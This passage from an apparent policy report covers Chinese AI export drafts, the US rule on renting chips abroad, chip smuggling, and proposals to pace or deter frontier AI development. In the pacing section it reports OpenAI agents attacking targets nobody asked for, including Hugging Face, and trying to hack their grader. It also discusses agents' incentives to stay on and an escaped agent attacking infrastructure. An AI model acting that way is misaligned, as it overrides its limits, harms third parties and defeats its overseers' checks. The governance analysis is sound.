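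The draft could also be useful in negotiations. The two governments had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. Chinese negotiators can soften a draft without repealing a law, and Rong calls the list a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance. The agent entries would probably give China little leverage, since American companies already have good scaffolds. The solar entries, which include some manufacturing equipment, may give it more.

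MOFCOM says the restrictions target no country, which is accurate in that they name none. But the ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. Yuyuan Tantian criticises the United States for sorting countries into camps, yet this promise would also favour one group over the rest.

### How much the exemptions let through

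The exemption for published technology covers many of the Chinese models that foreigners use most. According to Rong, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would face no real restriction even though they meet at least one threshold. ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because Baidu has kept its weights private. A foreign company could therefore download one Chinese model freely, but its supplier would need a licence before it could install another of similar size.

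The exemption may encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. A company that cannot easily license a closed model to a foreign partner could release the weights and charge for help using them. The exemption also protects China's position as the main source of leading open-weight models, which brings its developers users and influence in countries that cannot build such models themselves.

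An automatic licence still gives the government some power over new releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had to tell MOFCOM about technology that they might otherwise have published without notice. Yuyuan Tantian reports that both companies completed the procedure smoothly, but it is a state-affiliated account, and two successful cases do not show how officials would treat a model that worried them. If the final rules keep this procedure, the government could slow a release by no longer granting the licence automatically, but it could do nothing about copies already in circulation.

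The exemption for service access leaves a different gap. A foreign developer could use that access to distil a Chinese agent, and MOFCOM has not proposed to treat distillation as an export. Chinese companies may have less to lose from distillation while the best American models are ahead of theirs, and they need the income from foreign customers.

MOFCOM's distinction is close to BIS's traditional view of remote software use, which the June order on Fable 5 departed from. Under the Chinese draft, a customer in Canada could keep using a closed Chinese model through its app but could not install it on a company server unless the developer had a licence.

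## The US rule on renting computing power abroad

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, those companies could legally rent the use of chips that they could not import. The rule affects Chinese agents only by limiting the chips on which developers can train and run them, and does not regulate agents or models themselves.

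### Why agents need so many chips

An agent's model rereads the record of earlier steps at every turn. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each one adds 2,500 tokens to the record. Over the whole task, the model reads

2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2.05 million tokens

although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. An 80-step task would take 8.1 million tokens, nearly four times as many. Developers can store the processed form of earlier text, which makes rereading cheaper but not free.

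Measurements of real agents give totals of this size. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software repairs. The average repair used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding problem that a model answers in one reply, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The repair that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

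At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the 40-step task costs about $2, while a single answer that uses 1/3,500 as many tokens costs less than a tenth of a cent. Harder tasks cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so a thousand such runs would cost $168,000. A state can easily afford that, but running them all at once also takes enough chips to run a thousand copies of the model for about 15 hours. A shortage of chips can therefore limit how many agents a country runs, even if it has the money to run more.

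### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later. BIS defines the controlled chips partly by their total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In January 2026 the Trump administration partly reopened the Chinese market. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000, an independent laboratory in the United States must test them, and a seller may ship China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to American customers.

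The January rule also made exporters list any remote users in China and several other countries, which shows that officials were already worried about rented chips. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia.

A buyer restricted by US chip controls could instead rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS had treated such rentals, like other remote use, as outside the export rules since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls were designed on the assumption that restricted buyers could not get equivalent computing power through the cloud, but did nothing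 to stop them from doing so.

### What the new rule requires

The rule covers customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides such customers with "significant" computing power. BIS will decide applications case by case.

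Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several that are linked to work as one. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. The rule would apply to a hypothetical company in Malaysia that wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, because those 1,000 have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. If the company planned to rent out only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and this part of the rule would not apply.

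The threshold is low for training a leading model but fairly generous for running agents. At 16 bits per number, a TPP of 12 million amounts to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If training uses the chips at 40% of their maximum speed, a 100-day run provides

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is less than 3% of the 10²⁶ FLOP in China's draft threshold for models. The hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model from that discussion, with 50 billion active parameters, would take almost a year to train.

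Running that model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for a task of 2 million tokens. Even at 10% of their maximum speed, the same chips could complete about 32,000 such tasks a day. A customer could also rent a similar amount of computing power at several unlinked data centres. This would be of little use for one large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but separate agents can run in different data centres.

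The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes customers. If the Malaysian company bought its chips for local banks and later rented 1,000 of them to the Chinese developer, it would need a licence for the change of use. Companies that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

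The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, because the bureau considers them less dangerous. The exemption could be hard to police, since the same chips can run a video recommender during the day and train a model at night.

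Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Malaysian company would therefore need a licence even if it served only local banks.

An American company building a data centre next door would not need a licence, because this part of the rule excludes buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The American company would still need a licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese customers from that site.

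The rule also affects foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries and chip packagers already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country such as China. This will make it harder for a Chinese company to have an AI chip made abroad by presenting it as something else.

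### What the rule leaves open

The rule depends on what exporters and data centres know about their customers. They must check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement is based on where a company has its headquarters. A startup that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, as Manus did, might be able to rent unlimited computing power unless its ultimate parent was still Chinese.

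The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. The rule controls the export or transfer of a chip, which is clearly within BIS's power, and does not declare remote use an export. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the position BIS took in 2009 without abandoning it. But Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether data centres acted legally when they served Chinese customers in the past.

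This approach does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because the chips never leave the United States. The House's Remote Access Security Act, which has a Senate version, would give BIS firmer authority over foreign data centres and might let it cover American ones too.

### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) In the rule itself, BIS adds that rented chips could help train models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development.

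*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the US investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month.

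The case became a political problem in November 2026, when leaks revealed an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Jensen Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

Hours after his return, on November 23, the Commerce Department announced the addition of Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. BIS will refuse licence applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant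 risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations continue.

The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since the January rule and the House bill had already dealt with remote users. It may also explain who wrote the rule. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

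### Two scenarios for the gap in computing power

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. In both scenarios, the result for 2030 depends on how well China expands its own chip production.

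| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the strict scenario, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times China's, compared with 6 times without strict enforcement. If American capacity is about the same either way, Washington would cut Chinese firms' computing power that year roughly in half by closing off renting, smuggling and H200 sales.

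Rhodium Group expects neither scenario to happen in full. It thinks Washington will more likely alternate between them, because US officials fear Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting between the two camps.

The projections combine forecasts of chip production, smuggling and political decisions, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting the gap in a given year. The present gap is easier to check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of about five to one. These figures are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

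### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang plausibly argues that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips. A Chinese company that can neither import nor rent Nvidia chips has to buy from domestic suppliers, which then have more money to invest. The foundry changes add to this pressure by making it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad.

In Rhodium Group's figures, the effect of strict enforcement on the 2030 gap depends on whether the policy changes Chinese production. If it doesn't, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap than a transactional policy, whether production grows slowly or quickly. But if production would grow slowly under a transactional policy and quickly under strict enforcement, the gap would be fivefold either way, and strict enforcement would have meant giving up years of US sales to China. It would still have given the United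 States a larger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal to people who expect recursive self-improvement to come soon and be decisive.

Supporters of controls can reply that China is pursuing self-reliance anyway. Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to do without American chips even when it could have them, and expects this to continue if American policy stays mixed. If so, selling more chips would do less to keep China dependent than Huang hopes. Controls alone are therefore unlikely to cause the full shift from slow to quick growth, although they could still speed up an effort already under way.

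### Whether smuggling defeats them

Chip smuggling is extensive. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, more than 40 times the number of H200s needed to reach the new rule's threshold. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California server company. Prosecutors allege that the company sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false paperwork.

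Inspections can fail too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men connected with the server company Super Micro. They allegedly sent real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald, who favour controls, accept that enforcement is weak and that BIS has too little money and outdated technology. They argue that checks are worth having even if some smugglers evade them, because they make evasion more expensive. One of their proposals is to ask a customer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a company that had already sent them to China could not do.

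Another method is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is within about 200 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though it cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse.

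It also doesn't show who is renting a chip. To find out, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer and checking whether a customer's stated purpose fits its business. Company structures can make this difficult. BIS has suspended until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Until then, a listed company's new subsidiary might not automatically face the same restrictions.

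The scale of smuggling is strong evidence that the controls are being evaded, but weaker evidence that they achieve nothing. Chinese firms still have far less computing power than American ones, and smuggled chips are more expensive and harder to get or have repaired. If Rhodium Group is right that the three channels supply about half of China's computing power, better enforcement could make a large difference.

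### Whether efficient models need fewer chips

Developers can do more with the same chips by improving their models. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same software repairs. They also found that runs with more tokens were not reliably more accurate, partly because agents kept viewing and editing the same files. Users can also reduce token use by writing better instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that some tasks then take far fewer tokens.

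Costs can fall quickly. Breaking into AISI's hardened network cost about 39% as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. Three more reductions of that size would cut the cost by a further factor of about 17. If those savings came from using less computing power, they would more than make up for having one-twelfth as many chips for that task.

American companies can use the same methods, however, and with twelve times the chips they can run twelve times as many agents or experiments. Efficiency therefore does little to help China catch up where the two countries compete on quantity, as in AI research. It helps much more with tasks that require only a certain level of ability, such as breaking into a particular network. A shortage of chips may delay China's agents in reaching that level by months or years, but each gain in efficiency shortens the delay.

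## Proposals to limit the development of autonomous AI

Export controls and investment rules limit who can receive an AI system, but they do not stop a company from building a more powerful one for use in its own country. Researchers, AI executives and some governments now want limits on development itself. Some want to stop developers from building fully autonomous agents, while others want to slow the use of AI in AI research. Under a more aggressive proposal, states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

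### Keeping people in control of agents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They reviewed agent products and research, weighed the benefits and risks for values such as safety and privacy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. An agent that drafts an email can do little harm if its user reads the draft before sending it. If the agent can also send the email, open the user's files and write new programs to get around obstacles, a mistake can spread before anyone notices.

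One objection to these proposals is that someone will build fully autonomous agents anyway, because agents are more useful when they need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. A hospital might agree, since it can wait for a doctor's approval, but a state's hackers have less reason to, because they want an agent that works through the night without asking permission.

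Human control can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it, as happened with code review at the software company that doubled its output.

A legal ban would also need to define "beyond constraints set in advance" clearly. Coding agents already write and run their own code, and a user could turn a permitted agent into a forbidden one by loosening the scaffold's limits. The proposal therefore works better as a rule for how companies deploy agents than for which models they may train.

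### Intelligence without goals

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want developers to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but not pursue goals of its own.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining great ability with goals. Training rewards an agent for achieving things, and an agent with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help it succeed. Developers cannot yet reliably check whether a very capable agent's goals conflict with their own. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose building very capable AI without goals.

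A Scientist AI would have one part that develops theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world, so training would not reward it for changing anything. Developers could also restrict it to counterfactual questions about what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may come true because it causes customers to withdraw their money. The restriction would remove any incentive for the system to choose answers for their effects.

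Bengio and colleagues have two replies to the objection that companies will build agents anyway. First, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other companies' agents by estimating the risk of each proposed action and allowing it only if

P(harm | action, context) < ε

where *ε* is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The limit has to be very low. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions a month that only just pass, about one of them will cause harm each month. The system would therefore have to estimate the probability of very rare events accurately.

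Second, a Scientist AI could help people design more capable AI, a task that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. This would let a careful developer keep some of the benefits of automated research.

Neither reply deals fully with a developer who does not care about the risk. A guardrail protects only against agents whose owners install it. A user could also put a Scientist AI in a scaffold, repeatedly ask which command would best achieve some goal, and run each answer. The model would still have no goals of its own, but the combined system would behave much like an agent.

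### The call to pace AI research

Most recent proposals would let companies build agents but slow the use of those agents to help build their successors. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

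In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked for support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to prepare for future coordination. They believed that the world could not slow all the leading developers together even if it wanted to.

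According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), all the companies might prefer to move more slowly, but any company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to the others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

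Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how powerful agents might go wrong. He thinks researchers can now study such failures directly, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the danger.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
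- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Once models reached certain levels of ability, developers could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

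The June 2026 US framework covers access to models before release. Amodei's plan would start earlier, because a model can speed up research inside a company for months before any customer uses it. He also wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, which the June order against Anthropic lacked.

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei suggests that a company be required to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. During that time, researchers could keep using the previous model and could use the new one for safety work.

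The delay depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days postpones later results by

d = w × (1 − 1/g)

A 90-day wait delays research by 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, by 45 days if it doubles the speed, and by 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, and more as self-improvement becomes stronger. If each new model needs help from the one before it, a 90-day wait also limits development to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

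Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model developed by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027. The wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid Amodei's rule by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

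Either way, the wait would add much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. To gain that much time, the wait would have to be much longer, or the rest of the plan would have to provide most of the delay.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Applying the 14-day wait to every future model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

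Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. This may matter more than a delay of a few days, since a slowdown reduces risk only if someone uses the time for such work.

A waiting period also requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and help a company train a stronger one. A company could allow such work in good faith and still lose part of the benefit of waiting.

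### Why Amodei wants to slow China too

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Lifland's estimate of three and a half to five months is right, the proposed wait could use up about 30% to 80% of that lead, assuming China did not slow down at all.

Amodei therefore also wants tighter export controls. Restricting China's access to chips could lengthen the American lead and give American developers more time for safety work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three export-control bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Slowing frontier development in America would also slow China somewhat if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, though nobody knows by how much.

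Amodei also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety. But Chinese officials could see a slowdown combined with chip controls as a way to preserve America's lead, particularly if Washington asked China to accept limits too.

Lifland would put more effort into an international agreement. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would test China's intentions, but the United States would give up part of its lead before learning them.

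### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. The charge is that large AI companies want rules they can afford to follow but new competitors cannot. In September Sacks had already called fears about AI a "panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that a prominent resignation from Anthropic over safety was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

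Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf takes Amodei's warning seriously but does not think AI companies should regulate themselves.

The charge applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Mandatory audits could burden smaller companies, although the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period would usually set the leader back most, because it would be the first to have a model strong enough to trigger the wait, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

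In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks also argues that companies need no permission to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that this is true of a company acting alone, but it also shows the limits of acting alone, since Anthropic chose less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone.

An agreement among AI companies to limit development could also violate antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the accusation that AI companies want to suspend the law to "form a cartel". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September over their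 leaders' public support for a slowdown. The subscribers would need to show further evidence of an agreement, because publicly supporting the same policy is not by itself an agreement to carry it out.

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. The legislation he proposed in November would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be following a law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

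The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord in which they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's plan also found little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may improve the plan's chances, but Trump could veto a bill.

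### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to limit each other even without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and at the time Wang ran Scale AI, the contractor for the Pentagon's planning agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the attempt succeeds, the rival may gain overwhelming military power. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. A state that saw such an attempt coming would try to stop it. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual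 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the basic conditions for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exist, because data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to damage. To make MAIM more stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow more transparency about what happens inside them.

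Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. False alarms are a serious problem if few projects are real attempts at dominance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are such attempts, and an intelligence service detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 real attempts and 49 harmless projects, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong.

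States would also have to agree on a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that conducts AI research by itself, but this research is being automated gradually. A rival could not easily observe how much of a company's research AI does, or decide whether 50% or 90% should trigger an attack. If the rival waited for full automation, it might act too late.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn about escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM threatens an attack to prevent research whose purpose may be unclear. A state attacked in this way might retaliate, especially if missiles hit its territory. The threat also encourages states to hide or disperse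 their data centres, which makes detection harder.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information or perfectly clear red lines. This is reasonable for covert sabotage, where a mistake might set the victim's training back a few weeks, but much less reassuring for a missile strike. Even successful sabotage would probably only delay a project, since the staff would keep their know-how and might have copies of the weights elsewhere.

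### Agreements between states

Governments have begun to discuss less dangerous ways to limit the risks. None of the four main initiatives would yet require any country to slow down.

| Initiative | What it would cover | Who has joined | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | The United States and China, in principle | Mostly by comparing warnings with each side's own intelligence |
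| Paris Call | Outside testing, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testers, but only "where appropriate" |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness, independent checks and beneficial use | Nobody yet; Britain wants the G20 to agree in 2027 | Independent experts, under standards still to come |
| UN framework | Management of AI risks worldwide | Nobody yet | Independent oversight, with no agreed design |

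The United States proposed an AI incident alert channel to Chinese officials on September 20. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip controls. Their absence made agreement easier, but they are the restriction that matters most to Beijing. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft.

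During President Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two countries agreed to set up the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The visit did not produce a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump had ordered the dialogue. In EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, Bessent describes the channel as still planned and says the talks will cover testing models before deployment and maintaining human oversight.

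A working communication channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident. This would help only if Beijing believed the message, and a state could send the same message to disguise a deliberate attack.

The Paris Call, published on November 9, has more members but lacks the most important states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to its text, no state or company can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*,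 2026), which makes the missing signatures matter more.

Britain hopes to include more countries through the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan for a Manchester Compact on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI warned the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Governments could therefore agree that AI must stay under human control without knowing how to test whether it will.

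Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 usually works by consensus, so either country could weaken a declaration, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Britain is also putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain is asking other countries to accept principles it has not yet put into a dedicated law.

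UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree on a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN framework could include countries outside the G20, which AI will also affect. But a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and a few states hold nearly all the computing power that matters.

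### Checking compliance

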